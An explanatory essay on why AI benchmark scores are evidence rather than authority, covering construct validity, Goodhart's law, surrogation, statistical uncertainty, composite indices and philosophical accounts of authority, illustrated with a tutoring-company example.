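# Goals and metrics in AI evaluation: why a benchmark score is evidence and not authority

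## Goals, metrics and benchmarks

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. The number a system gets is its score. Companies put scores in announcements of new models, scientists use them to decide which methods to pursue, and customers and governments read them for hints about what a system can do and whether it is safe. Most of these readers care less about the test itself than about the goal, which is the outcome they want from the system. A hospital wants sound medical advice, and a software firm wants code that works and that its engineers can maintain. People often have no direct way to measure the goal, so they judge how well a system meets it from the score, which is public, easy to obtain and easy to compare.

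### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, distinguishes between a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Human writers composed about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. GSM8K is easy by current standards, but its simplicity lets a reader see every part.

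In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find how many she sold altogether. The worked solution, which also appears in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), is to halve 48 to get 24, then add the two numbers to get 72.

The phenomenon is the ability being tested, which in GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so it has to be inferred from the system's answers. Psychologists call a property of this kind, such as personality, a construct. The task is what the system has to do, which here is to give short answers to word problems. The metric is the rule that turns those answers into a number. GSM8K uses exact match, the share of problems where the system's final answer equals the reference answer. The grader is whatever applies the rule. It can be a few lines of code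 for GSM8K, but for an essay or a medical consultation it may be a doctor or another language model. The claim is what somebody concludes from the score.

Exact match can reward flawed reasoning and reject a correct answer, as the problem about Natalia's clips shows. If a system writes that she sold 24 in April and 48 in May, for a total of 72, it gets full marks despite swapping the months. If another system reasons correctly but ends with "six dozen", a strict matching program marks it wrong. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged the first problem, writing that some solutions reach the right final answer through flawed reasoning. Exact match is probably still a sensible choice, since a program can check a thousand final answers in seconds and nobody will dispute the result. But the metric counts only right answers, so any conclusion about the reasoning behind them is an inference.

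How well a benchmark score supports a claim depends on the claim. A score of 90% is fairly good evidence that a system will solve about nine in ten new problems of the same sort, but the claim that the system can reason is much larger. The degree to which a score supports claims about a construct, such as reasoning, is its construct validity. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade school maths, but they are more careful about inferring logical reasoning from it. The problems test reading comprehension as well as logic, and nobody has separated the two. They also test arithmetic. OpenAI gave its own models a calculator, so a laboratory that does not may get a different score even if its models reason equally well. Models have also done markedly worse on newly written questions of the same type, probably because of contamination, the presence of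 test questions or answers in a model's training data.

Suppose a company is choosing a model for a homework tutor, and its goal is for children to understand fractions better by the end of the year. It cannot test every model for a year, so it looks up their GSM8K scores. The score is a proxy, a metric used in place of a goal because the goal is hard to measure. The company infers reasoning ability from right answers, and good teaching from reasoning ability. The second inference may well be weaker, because a system can solve every problem and still explain the solutions badly.

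### Training, testing and optimisation pressure

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts the parameters so that the program gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train the model further on examples they choose, which is called fine-tuning. They often also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

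An agent is a language model that can act. Software shows the model something like a web page, carries out the click or command it produces in reply, and repeats this until the task ends. Researchers test agents in contained copies of real settings, such as a mock shopping website with errands collected from real people. The grader usually checks the result of the agent's actions, such as whether it bought the right item or whether a program now runs, rather than a written answer.

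Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects or trains for a high score. A laboratory applies a little when it tests two finished models once and keeps the higher-scoring one, and a lot when it trains a model on many problems written to resemble the test.

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues made what they called a naive extrapolation from their fine-tuning results. They estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math. That is about 57,000 times the size of their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. *TinyGSM* (2023) described a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score rose from 44.6% to 68.2% after fine-tuning on synthetic GSM8K-style problems and solutions, all written by a larger model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Small models passed 80% when a second small model picked the best of several answers.

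The small model surely got better at school word problems, which is a real gain for anyone who needs such problems solved, and nothing about this was underhand. But people had read a high GSM8K score as a sign of broader mathematical ability, and that reading made most sense for models that had not been trained mainly on this one kind of question. A score of 68% is therefore weaker evidence of broader ability when the model was trained mainly on similar problems.

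A second result in the 2021 paper shows the effect of pressure on a proxy more clearly. Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a given solution was correct. For each test problem, they had the first model write many solutions, usually 100, and returned the one the verifier rated highest. This raised performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier's rating was a proxy for correctness, and choosing from more candidates put more pressure on that proxy. When they varied the number of candidates for a 6-billion-parameter model, performance rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell. They attribute the fall to a wide enough search eventually turning up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

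### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Social scientists described this sort of failure long before language models existed. Two versions date from the 1970s and a third from 1997, and people now tend to conflate them.

Donald Campbell was an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples is policing. The article *Campbell's Law* recounts that if a city judges its officers by the proportion of crimes they solve, they may leave complaints unrecorded, delay recording them until the case is closed, or press suspects to confess in plea bargains to crimes they did not commit. In schools,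 Campbell thought, achievement tests "may well be valuable indicators of general school achievement" as long as teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. Once the scores become the purpose of the teaching, the tests lose that value and the teaching suffers too.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, was writing about the narrower subject of monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had previously had a stable relationship with it. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), that relationship broke down after the banks adopted the quantities as targets. Goodhart's remark comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, reprinted in a collection as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. In the wording that Goodhart (2006) later applied to the euro area,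 a statistical pattern that people have observed "will tend to collapse" once someone leans on it to control the economy.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. Once a measure becomes a target, she wrote, it "ceases to be a good measure". She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had made much the same point a year earlier. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

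Goodhart's claim is about a correlation between two quantities. It doesn't require cheating, and it leaves open whether anything else suffers. Campbell claims that both the indicator and the underlying activity get worse, and both effects can vary in degree. Strathern's version covers every kind of measure and allows no degrees, which makes it too strong if taken literally. The OpenAI verifier was the target of a search from the second candidate onwards, but it remained a good guide until about the four-hundredth. The defensible form of Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. How much less reliable it becomes, and how soon, still has to be measured.

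According to a commentary from the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, Campbell thought that measurement was essential, that distortion was a known hazard, and that practical steps could limit it. The commentary is a reply to opponents of standardised testing and takes a side in that dispute, but Campbell's remark about achievement tests supports this interpretation.

### Surrogation

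While Campbell and Goodhart were concerned with what happens to a measure, researchers in management accounting have studied what happens to the people who use one. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) gave the name surrogation to managers' tendency to "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". For example, a firm that wants satisfied customers sends out a survey, and after a while its managers treat the survey result as if it were customer satisfaction.

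The three researchers ran two experiments on how pay affects the habit of confusing a measure with the aim it stands for. They compared managers paid on a single measure of a strategic aim with managers paid on several measures of the same aim. They expected the habit to be strongest with a single measure, because people often replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing, and a question about one number is very easy. As they expected, managers paid on several measures were less inclined to confuse the measure with the aim. Greed does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the habit persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and when they changed it so that maximising the measure left the manager worse off.

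Pay can produce the same behaviour as surrogation even when people don't confuse the measure with the goal. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, had 80 online workers play the manager of a city water plant and choose among nine treatments that traded water quality against savings. Half were paid a fixed sum and half were paid a fifth of the savings. On a scale from one to nine, with higher numbers meaning greater savings, the average choice was 4.56 in the first group and 6.98 in the second. This result is consistent with surrogation, but it is equally consistent with people understanding the difference between the measure and the goal and choosing the higher pay.

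An experiment by Jeremiah Bentley, described in Strategic Finance's *let me explain!*, separates the two better. Bentley asked experienced chess players to bet on the winner from a series of positions. For each position they saw the material count, which only adds up the pieces each side has left. Bentley matched the positions using a computer's evaluation, which is a better guide to who is winning because it also considers where the pieces stand. In one pair the evaluations were nearly identical (4.34 and 4.36), but the first position had a material advantage of 4 and the second had none. Good players should bet about the same on both, so larger bets on the first kind of position show a bias towards the material count.

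The players bet for themselves, then for a boss who divided a bonus among them, then for themselves again. The boss saw the material count and the bets but never the board. All the players wrote down their reasons, but only half knew that the boss would read them. Those players, who could explain themselves, bet much as they had at the start. Among the others, the bias towards material grew as soon as they had a boss to please, which might be simple prudence. The bias persisted in the third round, when nobody was judging them and it could only cost them money.

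People may confuse a goal with its measure even when their pay doesn't depend on the measure. *Surrogation: The Roles of Measurement and Cognitive Effort* found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause this confusion. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, reports that managers who had selected the strategy themselves were less prone to confuse it with its measures. Taking part in the discussion without making the choice did not have the same effect.

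The people studied were managers, online workers and chess players, so applying the findings to readers of AI benchmarks is an extrapolation. It seems a small one, because a published score is a single prominent number for something abstract, and most of its readers had no part in deciding what the test should measure. Addressing the problem need not mean using fewer metrics. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* argues that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics, and even the historian Jerry Muller, whom it cites as a leading critic, says the problem is "not metrics, but metric fixation".

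The company with the homework tutor still has to pick a model. It has a table of scores, but some of the models trained on problems very like the test, and the company has no measurement of how well any of them teaches a ten-year-old. It needs to work out what it can justifiably conclude from a high score and what it can justifiably decide.

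## From a test score to a claim about the goal

Suppose one of the models on the tutoring company's list solved 400 of 500 school mathematics problems, a score of 80%. To conclude from that score that the model will help children understand fractions, the company has to assume that the model would do about as well on other problems of the same sort, that it does well because it can reason mathematically, that it will reason just as well when a ten-year-old is typing the questions, and that children will learn from what it writes. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

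### From these questions to others like them

The 500 problems are a sample, and a different 500 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how different. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 500, the standard error is √(0.16/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A sample's score falls within two standard errors of the model's true rate about 95% of the time, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Another model that scored 82% may be no better. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

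The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If a benchmark has ten questions on each of 50 passages, a model that misreads one passage may miss all ten, and the real error is larger than the formula gives. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an Anthropic report in which Miller corrects for such clusters and argues that evaluators should report uncertainty alongside their scores. Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results.

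The right error bar also depends on what the reader wants to know. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-3, a guide to the statistics of AI benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* explains that the guide separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the larger universe of similar questions. If a model gives identical answers every time and gets 400 of 500 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no error, because a second run would produce the same answers. Its generalised accuracy still has a standard error of 1.8 points, because a different set of questions might have been harder.

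Real models vary from run to run, so their benchmark accuracy has some error too. NIST found that the simple formula's intervals are valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark while it is still unclear whether they differ on questions of that kind. Running each question several times removes some of the noise, but it cannot make up for having few questions.

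A current example is FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 programming tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran every task three times and got 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42% for each of the next three models. With 132 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of about 4.3 points for each score. Repeating the runs and giving every model the same tasks make the comparison somewhat more precise, but a four-point lead is still weak evidence that Opus would score highest on a new set of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the data from several agent benchmarks were consistent with no true difference between the models, though the models may still have differed in ways those benchmarks could not detect.

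This arithmetic doesn't help if the questions are unrepresentative, and benchmark makers rarely choose them at random. Bean and colleagues found that 7.0% of benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, while many used whatever data was available. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict performance with large numbers, which are hard for language models. Using ten thousand such questions would make the standard error very small but still wouldn't test performance with large numbers. Contamination can also invalidate the inference from a benchmark score to a broader ability.

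Evaluators sometimes skew the sample on purpose, for good reasons. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis scores models on only 40 of them because it dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. This makes the test better at separating strong models, but it also changes what the score means. GPT-6 Astra got 72% on the remaining 40 questions, and it would get 84% on the full set if it also solved the other 30. Both figures are correct, but the score on the harder subset is a poor estimate of how often the model can solve a research-level physics problem.

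### From answers to an ability

Inferring a construct such as mathematical reasoning from a pass rate takes more than a larger sample. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and they distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover everything important in the construct. A test of mathematical reasoning consisting only of word problems about shopping has poor content validity, because it leaves out geometry and proof. Convergent validity means that the score correlates with other measures of the same construct, so models that do well on one mathematics test also do well on another. Discriminant validity means that the score correlates less strongly with measures of different constructs. If a mathematics score correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with a second mathematics test, it probably reflects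 something more general than mathematics. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance on something people care about.

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers supply any of this. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189. A language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and kept 445. The reviewers completed a 21-item questionnaire for each article on what the benchmark was supposed to measure and how. The results suggest that problems often begin with the definition. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and the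 reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, including authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared their results with those of a similar benchmark, which is the obvious first check for convergence.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. For the 46 articles that two reviewers read, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covers academic benchmarks, not the private tests that companies run on their own models. Still, the errors would have to be very large to make 53.4% reassuring.

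Convergent and discriminant validity have a mathematical form, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies to language models. The latent factor model assumes that

**x** = L**f** + **e**

Here **x** is the list of one model's scores on *p* tests, and **f** is the list of its levels on a smaller number *k* of underlying abilities, called factors. L is a table of loadings, where each entry measures how strongly one test (the row) depends on one ability (the column). The last term, **e**, covers whatever is specific to a single test, such as a confusing instruction. Researchers observe only **x**, but they can estimate the rest from how test scores correlate across many models.

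In a model with one mathematical ability and three tests, all on a standard scale, two mathematics tests might have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on that ability, and a history quiz a loading of 0.2. The model then implies a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between the mathematics tests and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 between the first mathematics test and the quiz. The high loadings show convergent validity, and the low one shows discriminant validity.

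Kearns fitted this model to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose puzzles range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and it had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 groups, so the results show strong convergence but very little discrimination. The factor also rose with the number of parameters in a language model, and Kearns concludes that it is mostly a proxy for size. Bigger models do better at nearly everything, so two tests can correlate strongly without having any particular ability in common.

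The thesis then proposes a model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve. In this model, three factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They correspond roughly to counting and parsing, semantic intuition such as getting a joke, and multi-step reasoning. This picture is more believable, but the explanation based on size is shakier than Kearns suggests. Size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor, and a version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same three factors. The curve therefore seems to be mainly responsible for splitting the dominant factor.

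Kearns also tested prediction by withholding each group of tasks in turn and forecasting the best models' scores on it from their scores on the other groups. The new model had a lower average error than an existing method based on benchmark scores (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasts from model size alone had an average error of 3.56 and were the worst of the three on all 19 groups. Scores on some tests therefore carry information about performance on others that model size alone does not provide.

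*Beyond Scores* (2026) supports this for mathematics. It estimated the abilities of 41 models from one mathematics benchmark and used them to predict which questions each model would get right on another. The average accuracy of these predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across six pairings of benchmarks. So the tutoring company has decent grounds to think that a model that scores well on one mathematics exam will do well on the next. But all of this evidence only relates results on one test to results on another.

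### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that we should ask whether a benchmark score supports a particular claim, not whether the benchmark is valid in itself. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Anyone using a score should therefore write down the claim first and then work out what evidence it needs.

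In their procedure, the evidence needed depends on what the claim is about. A claim may concern a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a certain linear algebra textbook, or a construct, which can't be measured directly. If the claim is about the same criterion that the test measured, the evidence has to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result carries over to the setting in question. If it is about a different criterion, there should also be evidence that the score predicts that criterion. A claim about a construct also needs evidence of convergent and discriminant validity. Suppose a system does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Inferring that it can also do the textbook exercises is a modest step, but inferring that it reasons like a human expert is a much larger one, because human reasoning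 includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems barely test.

This is stricter than common practice about broad claims, but more generous to benchmarks than many of their critics are. A test that fails as a measure of reasoning can still support narrower claims. On the view Salaudeen and colleagues adopt, people may use Olympiad scores to predict textbook scores if the predictions are reliable, even if nobody can agree on what "mathematical reasoning" is.

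Their main worked example is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, which were meant to be hard for non-experts even with a search engine. AI companies have presented GPQA scores under the heading of graduate-level reasoning, as Anthropic did when it announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Suppose a model scores 80%.

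The score supports the claim that the model can answer other multiple-choice questions of this kind. Experts wrote the questions, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialised knowledge. The standard error is about 1.9 points. Salaudeen and colleagues have reservations, because some subfields may be missing and the original GPQA paper did not compare the results with other science tests of the same format. Even so, the claim is unlikely to be far wrong.

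A somewhat larger claim is that the model can answer graduate-level science questions in general, including ones that aren't multiple choice. This may well be true, but showing it would require comparing GPQA scores with marks on real graduate examinations, and the original paper contains no such comparison. The claim that the model can diagnose patients is even weaker, because it assumes both that GPQA measures scientific reasoning and that scientific reasoning is closely related to medical reasoning.

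The largest problem with claiming "graduate-level reasoning" is discriminant validity. A model could do well on GPQA by reasoning, by knowing a great deal of chemistry, or by having memorised similar questions, and the score does not separate these. "Graduate-level" is also less informative than it looks. NIST analysed the answers of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and found that the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Questions labelled as hard for undergraduates were about as difficult for the models, on average, as those labelled as expert level. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. But if they judged it correctly, "graduate-level" describes the people who would find a question hard, not a level of ability that the model has reached. The score falls well short of supporting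 a claim of "graduate-level reasoning", at least on the evidence in the GPQA paper, which is all that Salaudeen and colleagues considered.

### From the test to real use and the goal

Even if the tutoring company is satisfied that its model can reason about fractions, it still has to work out whether the model will do so in the product. Test questions are complete, correctly spelled and independent of each other, whereas children leave out half the problem, change their minds, and ask "why" four times in a row. Relying on the test score assumes that none of these differences matters much. The company can check this directly by testing under realistic conditions, but few benchmarks come close to this. Bean and colleagues found that under 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from an ordinary request, while 40.7% relied at least partly on artificial ones. In coding,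 some evaluators now consider both whether a change passes the tests and whether the project's maintainers would accept it.

An average score leaves out consistency, which users notice quickly. Suppose two models both score 80% on 100 tasks. The first solves the same 80 tasks every time and always fails the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If a customer needs a task done correctly five days running, the first model can do this for 80 of the tasks, while the second has a 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, chance on each. The first is much easier to work with because the customer can learn which 20 tasks not to give it. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real data. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but they were more consistent from run to run on the individual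 table questions.

*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment that Princeton researchers sent to NIST, argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective in its own right. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers call their findings preliminary, but say they are consistent with a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in deployment than on benchmarks. NIST has its own programme, ARIA, to study this gap. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA combines ordinary model testing with red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and field testing, in which people use it in realistic scenarios.

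Even a tutor that behaves perfectly might not achieve the company's goal. It could explain fractions clearly to children who copy down the answer and learn nothing. The final assumption is that using the tutor makes children understand more than they otherwise would. No test of the model alone can establish this, because the outcome also depends on what the children do. The best evidence would be a trial in which some classes get the tutor and others don't, and all of them sit the same test in June. The TEVV-Athlon framework, which NIST (2026) announced in August, is meant to give organisations a general structure for assessing real-world impact and outcomes of this sort.

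Uncertainty builds up quickly along such a chain. As an invented example, suppose that across models the benchmark score correlates at 0.8 with reasoning ability, reasoning ability at 0.7 with tutoring quality, and tutoring quality at 0.6 with how much children learn. If each factor is related to later ones only through those in between, and the relationships are roughly linear, the correlation between the score and learning is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34. Although each correlation in the chain is fairly strong, the score would account for only about 11% of the variance in learning. That is useful if the company knows nothing else, but a modest amount of direct evidence about learning could easily outweigh it.

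The company might also avoid some of this work by trying several models with real pupils. If pupils regularly learned more from the models with higher benchmark scores, the company could use the score without settling what reasoning is or how it leads to good teaching. It would have to check again from time to time, since a relationship that held for last year's models may not hold for models trained differently.

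### What a combined score can hide

Buyers often start from an average of many tests instead of a single one. Every benchmark has its own quirks and errors, and Kearns points out that many separate measurements of the same ability should give a better estimate than any one of them. This argument is weaker when the tests measure different things, because a high score on one can hide a low score on another.

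The Intelligence Index, a widely read ranking of language models, is an average of this second sort. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category contributes 25% of the score. One of the nine, AA-Omniscience, uses 3,000 factual questions to measure accuracy and hallucination rate. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate measures its tendency to guess when it does not know the answer, calculated as the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 236 wrongly and declines to answer the other 164 has an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 59% (236 out of 400).

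In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and was also second for accuracy on the factual questions. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 59% at the highest effort setting, which means that when it could not answer a question correctly, it guessed more than half the time.

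A model can rank so highly despite this because not guessing makes up only 5% of the index. With a guessing rate of 59%, GPT-6.2 Astra earned about 2 of the 5 points available. If it had never guessed, it would have gained about 3 more, as much as from raising its FrontierCode score by 20 percentage points. Accuracy has twice the weight, and guessing can only raise that score, since a correct guess counts as a correct answer and a wrong one scores the same as a blank.

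A model can have a higher combined score without being better at everything the score covers. On HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 difficult questions that is also part of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Half the questions test reasoning, and both models scored 78% on those. The whole gap came from the other half, which tests knowledge, where Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. Artificial Analysis found in October that Opus, the overall leader at the time, came first in three of the index's nine evaluations, and five other models led the other six.

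Artificial Analysis publishes every component and its weight, and warns that the index may not apply directly to every use. The weights reflect an unavoidable judgement about what matters to a typical customer, and they are unlikely to suit a company that tutors ten-year-olds. A child who gets a confident wrong answer about fractions may have no way of noticing, so a tutor's tendency to guess should probably count for far more than a twentieth of the score. The company would do better to look up that component separately and then measure it again on school mathematics, because the 59% comes from factual questions on a broad range of topics.

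## The difference between informing a decision and settling it

The tutoring company has found a model with a good mathematics score, but it has many doubts about what that score means for children learning fractions, and it still has to decide whether to launch. It could use the score as evidence, letting it raise its confidence in the model and weighing that against everything else it knows. Or it could use the score as an authority, by adopting a rule that the score alone decides. The company can tell which it is doing by asking whether any other discovery would change its decision. If it would launch a model that passed the test even after a disastrous trial in a school, it is treating the score as an authority.

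### How far a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a system meets its goal. It estimates that a system that meets the goal passes the test with probability 0.95, and that a system that doesn't passes with probability 0.20. Writing G for "the system meets the goal", the rule is

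P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) P(G) / [ P(pass | G) P(G) + P(pass | not G) P(not G) ]

which here is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.10), or about 83%. It may be easier to picture 1,000 systems, of which 500 meet the goal. Of those 500, 475 pass. Of the other 500, 100 pass. So 475 of the 575 systems that pass are good ones.

Now suppose developers train towards the test until systems that don't meet the goal pass with probability 0.80. The systems that pass still include 475 good ones, but they now include 400 bad ones too, so confidence after a pass is 475/875, or about 54%. The same score was fairly strong evidence before and is now almost no evidence.

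The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a pass if the system meets the goal divided by the probability of a pass if it doesn't, fell from 4.75 to about 1.19. A ratio of 1 would mean that a pass gave no information. A failure is still informative, though. Before the training, only 25 of the 425 systems that failed were good (6%), and afterwards 25 of 125 were (20%). The company could reasonably turn down a system for failing this test, even though it would learn almost nothing from a pass.

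The example assumes that the training raises scores without making any system better at the goal. Real training often raises scores partly by making systems better at the goal. When it does, the starting 50% should be higher and confidence would fall less.

Whether the company should launch depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. Suppose launching a bad tutor does three times as much harm as launching a good one does good. Launching is then worthwhile only if the company is more than 75% confident that the tutor is good. After a pass, it should launch in the original case, where its confidence is 83%, but not in the later one, where it is 54%. A company with the rule "launch if it passes" would launch both times. If a good launch counts as +1 and a bad one as −3, a company following that rule gains an average of 0.475 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.175 per system considered in the original case.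 After the developers have trained towards the test, it loses an average of 0.725 per system, whereas it would lose nothing by never launching.

### Raz on what an authority does

The idea of authority here comes from legal and political philosophy, above all from Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer starts from how an order affects the recipient's reasons.

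An ordinary reason adds weight to one side of a decision. If a friend recommends a restaurant, that counts in its favour, but rain or a long queue may count for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Raz thinks an authoritative directive instead combines a reason to do as directed with a reason not to act on certain competing reasons. Raz calls the second an exclusionary reason. It prevails by "winning not by weight but by kind", a phrase quoted in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021). An employee whose manager assigns a task can no longer refuse on the grounds that another task would be more efficient. The manager's authority has a limited scope, however, so the employee can still object that the task is dangerous or immoral.

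Raz compares this to a court case. The judge hears the arguments on both sides and gives a verdict, which then replaces those arguments. The parties can't reopen the matter by repeating them.

In Raz's account, the usual way to show that an authority is legitimate is to show that people do better, judged by the reasons they already had, if they follow its directives than if they work things out themselves. It must also not be more important for people to decide the matter for themselves, as it might be when choosing friends. Finally, they must be able to know that the authority meets these conditions. Placani doubts that people can often know this, partly because what counts as doing better may be too vague.

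Suppose a software company has a release rule, "ship if the score exceeds 90%". A score can't issue directives, so any authority belongs to the people who wrote the rule, and the score only determines what the rule requires on a given day. For an engineer on release day, the rule works much as Raz describes. If the model gets 91%, the rule excludes a colleague's worry about user complaints from being weighed against the score.

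Whether the gate deserves this role depends partly on whether the company ships better systems by following it than by judging each case. That may have been true when the company adopted the rule, but stopped being true once its developers started training towards the test. An engineer can't detect that change from a score of 91%.

The gate also differs from a court because a judge hears the evidence in a case before giving the verdict, while the people who wrote the gate did so before this model existed. A benchmark collects no information about user complaints or the contents of the training data, so if the gate excludes those considerations, it excludes reasons that nobody has weighed. The people who wrote it may have done this deliberately, because they thought such arguments would do more harm than good on release day. That belief is a judgement about the company's staff and needs its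 own evidence.

Some philosophers, including Heidi Hurd, object to Raz's whole idea because they think it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. In practice, people also seem to need the very deliberation the rule was supposed to save them in order to know when it should give way. Raz mainly replies that they should look out for cases where the rule clearly should give way, and follow it in all others. For the release gate, that would mean shipping at 91% without further debate unless someone finds a glaring problem, such as test questions in the training data.

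### Deferring to an expert or weighing their opinion

Raz was mainly concerned with action, but a benchmark score affects what people believe before it affects what they do. Linda Zagzebski extended his idea to belief. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) summarises this classical theory as one in which an authority's testimony replaces a person's existing evidence. On this pre-emption view, a patient whose doctor diagnoses shingles should believe the diagnosis because the doctor does, and set aside their own reasons for and against it. Jennifer Lackey and others defend the rival total evidence view, on which the patient should weigh the doctor's opinion, which may be very strong evidence, along with the rest of the evidence.

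Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the doctor is right 90% of the time and the patient 70%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right 0.27/0.34, or 79%, of the time. Pre-emption is attractive because it tells the patient to side with the doctor every time, and a patient who sometimes follows a hunch instead will be right less often.

The total evidence view recommends the same choices and also gets the confidence right. A patient who adopts the doctor's opinion will be 90% confident in every case. One who weighs both opinions will be 79% confident when they disagree and 95% confident when they agree, which could matter a lot if the treatment is risky. If a laboratory result then points the other way, this patient can take it into account. All of this requires patients to have a realistic idea of their own reliability. Someone who is right 70% of the time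 but believes it is 95% would do better to defer.

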